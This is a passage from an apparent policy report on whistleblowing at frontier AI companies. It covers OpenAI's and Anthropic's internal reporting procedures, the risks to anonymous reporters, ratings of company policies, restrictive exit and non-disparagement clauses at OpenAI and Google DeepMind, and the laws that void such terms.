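The reply is weaker when the authority cannot act. An employee who is told to take a secret only to the government will reasonably ask what the government can do with it. In California, it is still unclear what officials can do about a danger that breaks no law. If they can only put her report on file, she has more reason to go to a journalist, who may handle the secret far less carefully. Companies that want to keep their secrets out of the newspapers therefore benefit when regulators have the expertise and power to respond.

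## How a report moves through a company, and whether the reporter stays unknown

An employee who is worried about a model will usually tell her company before she tells an authority. According to *AI Companies*, by the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the SEC's report for 2021 showed that three-quarters of the people who received the agency's whistleblower awards had first tried to raise the matter at work. The figure leaves out anyone who reported internally and then gave up, so the share among all reporters is probably higher.

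Only OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough of their procedures for an outsider to trace how a report moves through the company. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* of 12 January 2026 covers workplace misconduct as well as dangers from its models (OpenAI, 2026). The policy's web page showed no later revision in July 2026.

Anthropic's public policy is narrower and deals with suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The company published this reporting policy in December 2025 and released a revision to staff in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, used a copy dated 24 March. The framework has since changed, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

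### Misconduct at OpenAI

An OpenAI employee can report misconduct to her manager, HR, the Legal or Compliance team, security investigators or the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI describes what happens next in seven steps:

1. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
2. It checks for conflicts of interest and gives a credible allegation to an investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security.
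3. The investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved.
4. The investigator or another suitable team tries to determine whether anyone broke the law or a company policy.
5. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, then reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline.
6. The company tells the reporter when it has resolved the matter. Unless there are extenuating circumstances, it also gives her an update within 30 days of her report.
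7. In some cases, including those about retaliation, the company may contact her again 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation to ask whether anyone has punished her.

The board has no fixed place in this sequence. The company may notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious enough.

If the engineer with the skipped test worked under this policy, she would have trouble before the second step, because OpenAI has a separate procedure for AI safety concerns and her case could fall under either one. Misconduct includes intentional violations of the company's AI safety policies, while the examples of safety concerns include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework. She does not know whether a manager deliberately waived the biological weapons test or forgot it, and it would take an investigation to find out. If he waived it deliberately, she is reporting misconduct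 and an investigator will interview him. If he forgot it, she may be reporting a safety concern, which does not lead to a formal investigation.

She can improve her chances of an investigation by mentioning the law. Departing from a published framework can violate SB 53 even if it's unintentional, and OpenAI treats violations of law as misconduct without asking about intent. A report that the release may have broken SB 53 therefore has a better claim to an investigation than one that only raises a worry about a missing test. The outcome shouldn't depend on how well an engineer knows the statute. OpenAI could fix this by investigating whenever a required test result is missing, then moving the case to the other procedure if the cause is innocent.

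Once an investigator has the case, the weak point is the fifth step, where a manager helps settle the outcome. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest when it chooses an investigator, but it does not describe a second check on that manager. If the manager had pressed for an early release, he would help decide how serious the omission was.

### Safety concerns at OpenAI

OpenAI prefers its staff to settle safety concerns through ordinary technical discussion, because judging them takes a lot of context. An employee who is uncomfortable with that, or who thinks the discussion has failed, can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then reviews the concern with subject-matter experts. They aim to determine whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information, and do not have to decide whether the employee is right.

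After the review, Compliance can either conclude that the right people are already making the decision or pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee of the company's board. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation.

The reviewer in the disputed threshold case thinks the model failed its cyberattack exercises mostly because it lacked simple tools. She loses the argument on the panel and goes to Compliance. Compliance finds that the panel had the authority to decide, that every member had seen the results and that she had been able to make her case. It could reasonably close the review on those findings without anyone examining whether she was right about the tools.

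Her best chance is to show that the panel lacked information. If nobody had repeated the exercises with the simple tools supplied, she could argue that the majority decided without a test that would have settled the question. Compliance can recognise a missing experiment much more easily than it can judge between two readings of the same graph. It would also help if the experts Compliance consulted had not sat on the panel, but OpenAI's published conflict check is part of the misconduct procedure, and the policy has no such check for choosing these experts.

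The policy also lists the deadlines only under misconduct. OpenAI will tell a person who raises a safety concern anonymously when the review is over, but it does not promise to give the reasons. It warns that some concerns will not be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction, because people can disagree in good faith. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) adds that the policy gives someone who disagrees with the result no appeal and no direct route to the board's safety committee.

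In one respect, OpenAI promises this reviewer more protection than the law provides. It forbids retaliation against anyone who reasonably believes a safety concern needs further attention, whether or not they foresee 50 deaths or a broken rule. AIWI cautions that an employee may be unable to enforce such a promise in court. American technology companies usually employ people "at will", meaning either side can end the job at any time, and these contracts typically preserve management's discretion.

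### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic's policy covers only one subject, so the engineer does not have to guess which procedure applies. Skipping a test that the framework required is a suspected breach, whatever the manager's reasons. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the first published version let staff report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the framework. Jared Kaplan held that post at the time. Reports about the officer's own conduct went to Anthropic's president.

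The February 2026 revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about a possible breach. This is useful to an engineer who cannot find a test result, since another team may have it. But an informal conversation does not count as a report under the policy. If a colleague promises to look into it and then forgets, the engineer may think an investigation has begun when it hasn't. To start the formal procedure, she has to make a report, preferably in writing.

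The Responsible Scaling Officer then investigates by default. He is well placed to find out what happened because he knows what the framework requires and who was responsible for each test, but he may also have approved the release. The engineer does not know who waived the test, so she cannot tell whether to send her report to him or to the president. The president is also an executive, and the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic no points for a separate channel for reports about senior executives or board members.

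Anthropic updates its board on these matters every quarter. This is more dependable than OpenAI's discretionary notice to the Audit Committee, but the board might not learn of a report made just after one update until the next, nearly three months later. By then the company may have released another model. A sensible rule would keep the quarterly update and also require immediate notice to the board when a report concerns a model the company has just released or is about to release.

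Anthropic's public policy is poorly suited to the dispute over the threshold, because a panel that follows the framework but misjudges the evidence has not obviously breached it. The officer would probably find no noncompliance. Anthropic also has a broader internal whistleblowing policy, and it told the Future of Life Institute that staff can report credible safety concerns even when no specific policy has been violated. It has not published the broader policy, so outsiders cannot tell who would hear the reviewer's argument or whether anyone would have to answer it.

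### Should insiders investigate?

The case for using insiders is strongest when the facts are technical. An outside lawyer who finds an empty folder may not know that the biology team stores its results elsewhere. She may also not notice that someone ran a test on an earlier, weaker version of the model. Insiders also already have access to the evidence, so the company does not have to reveal its secrets to anyone new.

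Insiders who handle reports work for people whose decisions they may have to criticise. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group that AIWI quotes, advises employees to be especially wary if the legal department handles reports, because company lawyers must serve the company's interests. OpenAI has since given its Compliance team the central role in handling reports. AIWI regards this as an improvement but still finds it unclear how independent the team is from Legal, HR and the executives.

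The companies describe their investigators as independent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each told the Future of Life Institute that the people who handle reports can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. Investigators with those powers can still lack independence if an executive sets their pay or decides what to do with their findings. The Institute scored companies out of 10 on whether they could show that the recipient of reports is impartial, and gave OpenAI 3, Anthropic 5 and Google 8.

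The two invented cases call for different investigators. In the skipped-test case, the technical question is simple and the danger is that someone will protect a colleague, so independence matters more than technical expertise. An investigator who answers to a board committee could lead, with an engineer from another team helping to search the files. In the disputed-threshold case, even an independent investigator cannot help much without understanding the exercises. The company would do better to find a specialist who took no part in the decision, and it may have to look outside its own staff.

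Companies can give outsiders access when they want to, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face breach. Investigating every report independently would be slow and expensive, and most reports do not need it. It is worth the time and money when a report names a senior executive or concerns the release of a dangerous model, because an internal investigator has the most to lose by finding fault in those cases.

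### How an anonymous reporter becomes known

OpenAI shares a confidential reporter's name with a limited number of people who need to know it. Employees covered by its EU appendix, unlike those in San Francisco, also have a written promise that the company will not reveal their identity beyond authorised staff without their explicit consent, unless the law requires it.

The details in an anonymous report can identify the person who wrote it. Suppose 40 people at a company could know about a worrying test result, and one of them reports it anonymously. To show that the report is genuine, she includes the date the team stopped the test and a remark a manager made afterwards. Twelve of the 40 knew the date and nine knew about the remark, but only three knew both.

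| What the report contains | People who could have written it |
|---|---|
| The result alone | 40 |
| The result and the date | 12 |
| The result and the remark | 9 |
| The result, the date and the remark | 3 |

Suppose a report mentions a date that 12 of 40 staff knew and a remark that nine of them knew, and that three people knew both. A manager who considered those three equally likely would have a one in three chance of picking the reporter at random, up from one in 40. An overlap of about three is what we should expect if knowing the date didn't affect a person's chance of knowing the remark, since 40 × 12/40 × 9/40 is 2.7. A third detail that half the staff knew would halve that number, so few reports of any length could hide who wrote them.

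In practice, people know more than the calculation assumes. If one of the three argued with the manager about the test a week earlier, the manager will suspect her first. He may be wrong, because the reporter could have heard a detail from a friend, and then a colleague who reported nothing faces the consequences. California's ban on retaliating against suspected reporters helps whether or not his suspicion is correct.

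The reporter could leave out both details and remain one of 40, but OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. She would do better to say where the evidence is without revealing how she learned of it. If she writes "The release file contains no biological test results," the investigator knows what to check, and anyone with access to the file could have written it. The investigator can often find the date and the remark without her help.

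The investigator can also reveal who she is. If he interviews only the three people who knew both details, everyone on the team will understand why. He should interview a larger group and request the files for several releases, so that the inquiry looks like a routine check. Even learning about the procedure can be risky. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned who had taken training on internal whistleblowing. That is one person's account, but a company can easily avoid the problem by giving everyone the training.

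Anonymity also makes retaliation harder to prove. An employee who says her manager punished her for a report must show that the punishment was connected to the report, and the manager can answer that he did not know who wrote it. If she reported confidentially, she has a record that the company knew it was her. Someone who expects retaliation may therefore be safer giving her name to a trustworthy recipient, provided it does not reach her manager.

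### Messages in both directions

An investigator can't ask questions of someone who sends an ordinary anonymous letter. A two-way messaging system lets him ask them, and the reporter can return to read and answer them without giving her name. She can begin with a statement that 40 people could have made and add details only if he needs them. Before answering each question, she can count how many people would know the answer.

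OpenAI's Integrity Line allows two-way communication, and the company says it cannot use metadata (the technical traces that a message leaves) to identify an anonymous reporter. Employees cannot check this themselves, so the line still lacks the verifiable anonymity that signatories of the Right to Warn letter asked for. An outside audit with published results would give staff a better reason to believe the company. Even then, the line's anonymity would not protect someone who reports from a work laptop that the company monitors.

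### Help from outside the company

An employee may want advice before she reports anything. AIWI directs insiders to pro bono lawyers and offers grants for whistleblowers' legal defence. It also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask questions of independent experts they help choose, without disclosing confidential information.

Third Opinion would suit the researcher who fears that a training change has made the model's written reasoning less reliable. She could ask whether such changes are generally dangerous and whether other specialists share her worry. It would help the reviewer on the cyberattack panel less, because her argument depends on particular results she cannot show. The expert could tell her whether missing tools often explain such failures, but not whether they explain the ones in her results.

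An outside body such as Psst, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, can hold a worker's account beyond the company's reach. Unlike an internal hotline, such a body could let the three people in the worked example come forward together, if each left an account with it and all agreed to act. Nobody would then have to guess which of them had spoken. Without such a body, each might wait for the others. The arrangement depends on the body's security and on whether an employee may lawfully hand over the material.

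Both organisations mainly help an employee decide where to take her concern and what to leave out. Neither can order a developer to produce a file or delay a release. AIWI advises anyone with a high-stakes concern to consult an independent lawyer before reporting it, even internally. This is sensible for the engineer with the skipped test, who may otherwise describe a breach of law as a vague worry. It would be excessive for everyday technical disagreements, because a company would catch fewer of its mistakes if researchers had to call a lawyer before raising each one.

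### What other companies have published

Most developers have published less than OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's code of conduct lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation, including against its extended workforce, and Google has given further details in its responses to the Future of Life Institute's surveys.

Meta makes its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy available to staff but publishes only a summary. It is also developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic risk and breaches of its safety framework, which employees could use anonymously. All such reports would ultimately go to its governance function, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. People who understand the subject would therefore see them, but an employee reporting one of those officials would need another route.

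The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) includes survey answers in which Anthropic and xAI said they had policies but kept them private. Anthropic has since published one of its policies, but xAI has not. Mistral, a French developer, says it has a whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel, but it has not released the policy. Alibaba instructs staff in its code of ethics to report violations to a compliance officer. The Institute found no public policy at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai.

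### How raters score the policies

The Future of Life Institute scored nine companies in its summer 2026 index, using evidence collected up to 3 June. It rated each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, most drawn from an international standard for whistleblowing systems (ISO 37002), guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce and the EU directive. It also added items specific to AI. It gave 0 where it had no information. The table shows the five highest-scoring companies. The overall score is the average of the five category scores.

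| Category | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage (8 items) | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation (7 items) | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation (5 items) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Oversight of the system (5 items) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions (4 items) | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

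Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0. The gap between the first four companies and the rest is large enough to be meaningful, but secrecy explains part of it, because a company that keeps a good policy private loses points for every item the Institute cannot see.

The order of the top three companies means very little. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 0 for two-way anonymous messaging, although OpenAI's policy describes it. Full marks on this item would raise OpenAI's overall score to 5.6. Google received 10 on all four AI safety items but 9 for the category, and correcting that would raise its overall score to 5.8 and put it first. Google's score had risen from 4.9 in the previous edition, although the company reported no changes to its policy.

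An employee choosing how to raise a concern would learn more from the category scores than from the overall score. OpenAI scored higher than Anthropic on investigation, mainly because it commits to acknowledging reports and giving updates within set times, while Anthropic received no points on either item. Anthropic scored higher on AI safety, partly because OpenAI's policy has little about reporting that the company misled regulators or outside evaluators.

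AIWI compared OpenAI's policy with the EU directive and Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems. It first assessed the three-page 2024 version and sent its findings to OpenAI, which replied that a revision was already under way. AIWI's preliminary view is that the new 13-page version significantly or partially addresses eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's.

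AIWI also compared OpenAI's new policy with SB 53. It found the basic elements in place, but no commitment to monthly updates throughout an investigation or to quarterly reports to officers and directors. OpenAI may do these things without mentioning them in the policy. AIWI found no separate process for allegations against senior leaders, but the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI full marks for having such a channel. The Institute also used the companies' survey answers, which may explain the difference.

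The two assessments do not independently confirm each other, because AIWI supported the Institute's research on whistleblowing policies and used the Institute's data in its own review. Both also assess what companies have written or said about themselves, so their scores do not measure whether an investigator meets the deadline, whether staff trust the investigator, or whether a manager quietly moves a reporter to a worse project. Meta's score rose from 2.2 to 4.7 between editions, while the Institute warned that the company's suppression of dissent undermined its written policy.

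### Numbers of reports and outcomes

The best evidence about a reporting channel would be a record of how people have used it and what followed. AIWI sorts companies into three levels of transparency. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that it has a policy. At Level 1, it publishes the policy in enough detail for outsiders to evaluate it. Level 2 requires evidence of results, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and the share of reporters who later left the company.

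No AI company in AIWI's assessment has reached Level 2. The Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies 0 for measuring how well their systems work. Anthropic has come closest, though it does not publish regular figures. It has committed to monitoring compliance with its reporting policy and to internal and external reviews. AIWI notes that Anthropic once informally shared information about use of the system during a review with METR.

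Companies in other industries have shown that publication is feasible. According to the Institute, Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens release annual whistleblowing statistics. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published figures on their cases. AI developers would have a weak case for treating the number of reports they received last year as a trade secret.

Companies could reasonably argue that publishing small numbers of reports might expose a reporter. If a company disclosed that it had received one report about biological testing in March, the team concerned might work out who sent it. The company can avoid this by publishing yearly totals in broad categories and withholding any breakdown that covers only a few people.

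The total number of reports would also be hard to interpret alone, because a year without reports could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody trusted the channel. Companies should therefore publish the share of anonymous reports, the time taken to reply, the number of allegations that investigators substantiated and the number of retaliation complaints. A low total would be easier to explain if companies also asked staff, in an anonymous survey, whether they know about the channel and would use it. The California Attorney General's annual summaries will not provide this information, because they will not cover reports that companies receive and settle internally.

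## Contract clauses that restrict what staff may say

A company can run a good reporting channel and still stop its staff from repeating a concern elsewhere. An employee's contract governs what she may tell a journalist or a conference audience, sometimes for the rest of her life. She usually signs it with her other hiring paperwork, and LawAI observes that very few people at that stage seriously consider turning down the job over it.

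### Four kinds of clause

A confidentiality clause, often called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, forbids employees from sharing information that the company has not made public. Every AI developer has good reason to use one, because its staff handle model weights, training methods, customers' data and test results that could help a criminal. The problem is usually that the clause is too broad. If a contract defines confidential information as anything an employee learns at work, it covers even the fact that nobody ran a safety test. LawAI thinks some companies draft clauses this broadly out of caution, not to silence anyone, but the wording still deters people from speaking.

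A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism. A former employee who reads a system card and calls the testing inadequate breaks the clause, even though she has revealed no secret. Companies often use these clauses to settle disputes. For example, a departing executive accepts a payment and both sides agree not to criticize each other, which keeps the dispute out of the press. Such an agreement is fair if it binds both sides and the executive can refuse it, but the clause is much harder to justify in a standard contract for every engineer.

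Some agreements also require the employee to keep the agreement itself secret. A company that settles a claim may reasonably want to hide the sum from future claimants. But if the secrecy also covers a ban on criticism, outsiders cannot tell a satisfied former employee from one who has promised not to complain. Several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024. *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that one of them, Cullen O'Keefe, said he had no non-disparagement obligation to the company. A colleague under a secret ban could not have disclosed it without breaking the agreement.

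The harshest terms put at risk an employee's vested equity, the shares or similar rights they have already earned by staying for an agreed period. A company might want the power to cancel this equity if an employee steals trade secrets for a competitor. But a term that cancels it because an employee criticised the company or refused to sign a new promise of silence threatens them with losing pay for work they have already done.

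### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI combined all four in the agreement it gave departing staff. Vox journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms in May 2024, in a passage that software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Former employees could not criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and merely acknowledging the agreement violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all of their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

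Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI that April, said he gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company later. He told The New York Times that his stake was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised within days. He wrote on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the term should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then reported on documents, signed by Altman, that let the company cancel former employees' equity or block them from selling it. On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it was releasing them from their non-disparagement terms, unless the promise was mutual, and would not cancel their vested equity. It also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit paperwork.

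This left open whether the agreements had also obstructed reports to the government. In July 2024 lawyers for a group of whistleblowers wrote to the SEC, alleging that OpenAI's agreements had:

- forbidden disparagement without an exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC;
- required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities;
- required staff to keep the agreements secret;
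- made staff give up the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators, and it published its reporting policy a few months later, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. That denial is about the company's intent, but an employee deciding whether to call a regulator would have had only the agreement's wording to go on. If the agreement required consent, she would have had good reason to hesitate.

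### Google DeepMind's lifelong clause

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026 over Google's work with the US and Israeli militaries. On 21 October she told the BBC that, in principle, she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had resigned earlier that month over the military work, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He pointed out that it had no exception for protected disclosures. Kirsch says he had raised this internally in a formal protected disclosure in September and that nothing changed, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

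Liguori's interview prompted colleagues to check their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens of them discussed it on an internal messaging platform. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Washington Post, notes that the contract the newspaper saw gave no end date for the obligation.

On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had updated its terms for new hires and removed the part that applied after they left. These steps still leave most staff with some restriction on paper:

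| | While employed | After leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Existing contracts with the clause | Ban on criticism remains | Ban remains in the contract, but Google says it will not enforce it |
| New hires | Ban on criticism remains | No ban |

NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that current staff told The Washington Post they want Google to delete the clause from existing contracts too. They are right to press for this. An executive's statement is weaker than an amended contract because a later executive may take a different view. English courts can hold a company to a clear promise that someone has relied on, but a former employee would have to go to court to find out whether the statement protected her. If Google does not intend to use the clause, deleting it would require little more than paperwork.

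*Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026) reports that Google also pointed to its dedicated channels for raising concerns and its anti-retaliation policies. Both were of little use to Liguori, because senior management had approved the military contracts she objected to and an internal report would have given Google no new information.

### What developers now promise

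Anthropic had used similar terms in some exit agreements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company was removing non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements. He said that anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. That October Anthropic added a commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy that any non-disparagement clause it offered would not stop people from raising safety concerns or require them to keep the clause secret.

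The three companies' exceptions differ. OpenAI released former staff from one-sided bans, whatever the subject of the criticism. Google's new contracts also allow criticism on any subject, but only after the employee leaves. Anthropic's commitment covers current and former staff but is limited to safety, so someone in Liguori's position might have to argue that a military contract is a safety concern. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy several times since 2024. An employee who wants to rely on the commitment should ask to have it written into her own contract, which the company can't revise on its own.

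Former employees of large technology companies have reason to take such clauses seriously. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published a book criticizing the company, its parent company Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her from promoting the book, Transformer reports. At a public event in London in late 2025, she stayed silent and gestured to her fellow speaker to answer whenever the conversation approached the subject of Facebook.

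### Rules that void silencing terms

SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, prohibits impeding anyone from communicating directly with the agency's staff about a possible securities law violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to prevent such communication breaks the rule, and so does threatening to enforce one. A company can also break it with wording alone. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 because its confidentiality statement warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs for discussing the matter without the legal department's approval. The agency said it knew of no case in which KBR had actually stopped anyone from coming forward.

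The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements required departing staff to give up whistleblower rewards. The allegations against OpenAI about prior consent and rewards closely resemble these two cases. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. It would not help an employee who wants to tell a newspaper, or even a biosecurity agency, that a model is dangerous.

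US trade-secret law gives immunity to employees who confidentially report suspected violations to a government official or a lawyer. The immunity protects an employee from liability under trade-secret law but does not expressly void her contract. A company could still accuse her of breaking her confidentiality agreement, although a court may well refuse on grounds of public policy to enforce the agreement against a report to the government. The statute also requires employers to mention the immunity in any contract that governs confidential information. An employer that omits this notice cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from that employee in a federal trade-secret case. An engineer can therefore learn something about her employer's attitude by checking whether her contract includes the notice.

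In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act voids any part of an agreement between a worker and her employer that would prevent her from making a protected disclosure, and leaves the rest in force. Kirsch's contract therefore could not have stopped him from making a protected disclosure, even though it contained no exception for one.

Section 43J might not have helped Liguori, because a protected disclosure must convey information about one of the wrongs the Act lists. She told the BBC she was ashamed to work at Google and had lost confidence in its ethical principles. These are opinions about lawful contracts, and of the four kinds of clause, only a non-disparagement clause is aimed directly at opinions.

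Clifford Chance's *Restrictions on non-disclosure agreements* (2026) describes British plans to limit clauses that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination, expressly including non-disparagement clauses. Under such a rule, a researcher could criticise how her company handled a harassment complaint but might still be unable to criticise its decision to release a model. Lawmakers who have accepted that the public interest outweighs a contract in harassment cases could extend the same rule to speech about serious dangers.

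California and the EU also void some terms. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making contracts that prevent covered employees from making disclosures the Act protects, and the EU Directive does not let workers sign away their rights under it. All these rules have the same limits as the whistleblower laws behind them, so in the disputed-threshold case they would probably not protect the reviewer who leaves and writes an article arguing that the panel misjudged the cyberattack results.

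### Why an unenforceable clause can still silence people

One DeepMind employee doubted that Google could enforce its ban but still expected it to keep others quiet. The employee told The Washington Post, as quoted by IBTimes UK, that if the ban has no legal force, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". Google may not have intended this, since companies copy old terms into new contracts without much thought, but the ban has the same effect on staff who read it either way.

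Few researchers can tell whether a contract clause is valid. That may depend on where they work, as it does for non-competes, which stop a person from joining a rival. Abdullahi reports in *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* that California courts will not enforce non-competes, while British courts will if the terms are reasonable. A DeepMind researcher in London who knows her non-compete is enforceable could easily assume that a ban on criticism in the same contract is too.

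The uncertainty matters more when staff could lose a lot of money. Consider a hypothetical researcher who has left a private AI company with $2 million in vested equity and $200,000 in savings. She wants to publish an article criticising the company's safety testing. Her lawyer tells her that a court would probably refuse to let the company cancel her equity, and she puts the chance of losing it all at 3%. Her expected loss is 3% of $2 million, or $60,000, while the article would earn her roughly nothing.

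The average loss understates the deterrent, because losing almost everything would hurt her disproportionately. Economists often assume that losing a given share of one's wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth (logarithmic utility). Losing the equity would leave her with one-eleventh of what she has, so on this assumption a 3% chance of losing it is as bad for her as a certain loss of about $153,000.

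| Chance of losing the equity | Expected loss | Certain loss that would be equally bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100,000 | $249,000 |
| 3% | $60,000 | $153,000 |
| 1% | $20,000 | $52,000 |
| 0% | $0 | $0 |

Suppose the article has a 5% chance of preventing $10 million of harm to other people. Its expected benefit to them is $500,000, more than three times its cost to her, so from society's point of view she should publish. But she bears the whole cost and receives almost none of the benefit. At a 3% risk, she would publish only if she cared about a dollar of harm to strangers at least 31% as much as a dollar of her own. Some people do, and Kokotajlo was willing to give up much more, but a company that relies on such people to speak up will hear from few of its former staff.

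A good legal opinion might reduce her estimate from 3% to 1%, which still leaves a deterrent of $52,000. A signed release from the company would reduce the deterrent to almost nothing. This is why the DeepMind staff are asking for amended contracts even though they already have a promise. It is also why OpenAI's former employees valued their release more than Altman's statement that the company had never cancelled anyone's equity, since a company rarely has to enforce a threat that works.

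The researcher may also be unable to sell her shares if they do not trade on an exchange. Staff of private AI companies generally sell through sales that the company organises, and the company may decide who can take part. Suppose she sees a 10% chance that the company will exclude her, and that being unable to sell for years would make the stake worth 30% less to her. Her expected loss is again $60,000, even if the company cancels none of her shares. Piper reported that OpenAI had told a departing employee who did not sign that he could not take part in future sales. OpenAI later said that current and former staff would have equal access.

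Unsellable equity also makes it harder to pay a lawyer. If defending a lawsuit cost $150,000, the researcher would spend three-quarters of her savings and could not sell her $2 million in equity to help cover it. The company could easily pay the same bill. DeepMind staff with vested shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, are better off because they can sell them on the stock market. They are more likely to fear a lawsuit or damage to their careers, which Liguori mentioned to the BBC.

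### Would a narrower clause do?

Transformer reports that executives fear generous rules would make their companies unmanageable, or let staff give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. Confidentiality also helps researchers speak frankly in meetings, because they do not expect a colleague to publish their remarks. Spider's Web adds that an employee can misjudge a risk, lack the full context or disagree with a lawful decision. The company may then be unable to correct her in public without revealing the confidential results that prove her wrong.

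A narrower agreement could meet most of these concerns:

- It would list what staff must keep secret, such as weights, training methods, customers' data, instructions for misuse and colleagues' private remarks.
- It would let current and former staff criticise the company's safety decisions, provided they reveal nothing on that list and do not claim to speak for the company.
- It would state that they may take any information about a danger, including secrets, to a suitable authority or their own lawyer.
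- It would allow them to show the agreement to anyone, and the company would give up any power to cancel vested equity or block its sale because of what they say.

If an employee sold the model weights to a rival, the company could still sue her and seek an injunction. The training-change case is harder, because the narrower agreement would forbid the researcher to describe the training method in public. She could say publicly that she had raised a concern about the company's ability to monitor its models, but she could give the details only to an authority. This would keep a valuable method from competitors, though the public would learn less.

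The reviewer in the disputed-threshold case would gain the most. She could write that she thought the model had crossed the threshold and explain that missing tools can hide a dangerous ability, without quoting the panel or publishing its results. The company might be embarrassed and might believe she is wrong, but it could reply or let an independent evaluator examine the results and publish a conclusion. If she stated something false and damaging as fact, the company could sue under ordinary defamation law.

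Confidentiality terms need the most careful drafting in cases like the skipped test. The absence of a result reveals nothing about how the model works, so it is of almost no use to a competitor. But a company could list "test results and plans" as confidential and so forbid the engineer to mention that the test never took place. The agreement should therefore say that whether the company kept a public safety promise is never confidential. The company would lose some control over its reputation, but it chose to make the promise in public and has no good claim to keep the breach private.

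Companies have a better argument for restricting what people say while they still work there. Most employers would object if an engineer publicly attacked a product while still working on it. But a ban that lasts until employment ends, like the one in Google's new contracts, encourages anyone with a serious public criticism to resign. An exception for safety criticism would avoid this with only modest drawbacks. Negotiated settlements could keep their mutual non-disparagement terms with the same exception, because two parties settling a pay dispute don't need to forbid warnings about a dangerous model.

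## Retaliation, and dismissals for mishandling information

A company that cannot enforce a ban on criticism can still dismiss an employee who criticizes it. It will rarely say that it dismissed her for raising a safety problem, so most disputes about retaliation concern whether its stated reason was the real one. These disputes are especially hard to settle when the company accuses her of mishandling confidential information, because warning of a danger usually requires telling someone else about it.

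### What counts as retaliation

Dismissal, demotion and pay cuts are the most obvious forms of retaliation for reporting a concern or refusing to take part in wrongdoing. A manager at an AI developer can also seriously harm a researcher by cutting her computing budget, taking her off the model she raised questions about, or removing her from the channel where colleagues discuss test results. If she leaves, he can give her an unenthusiastic reference, which matters a lot in a field with so few employers.

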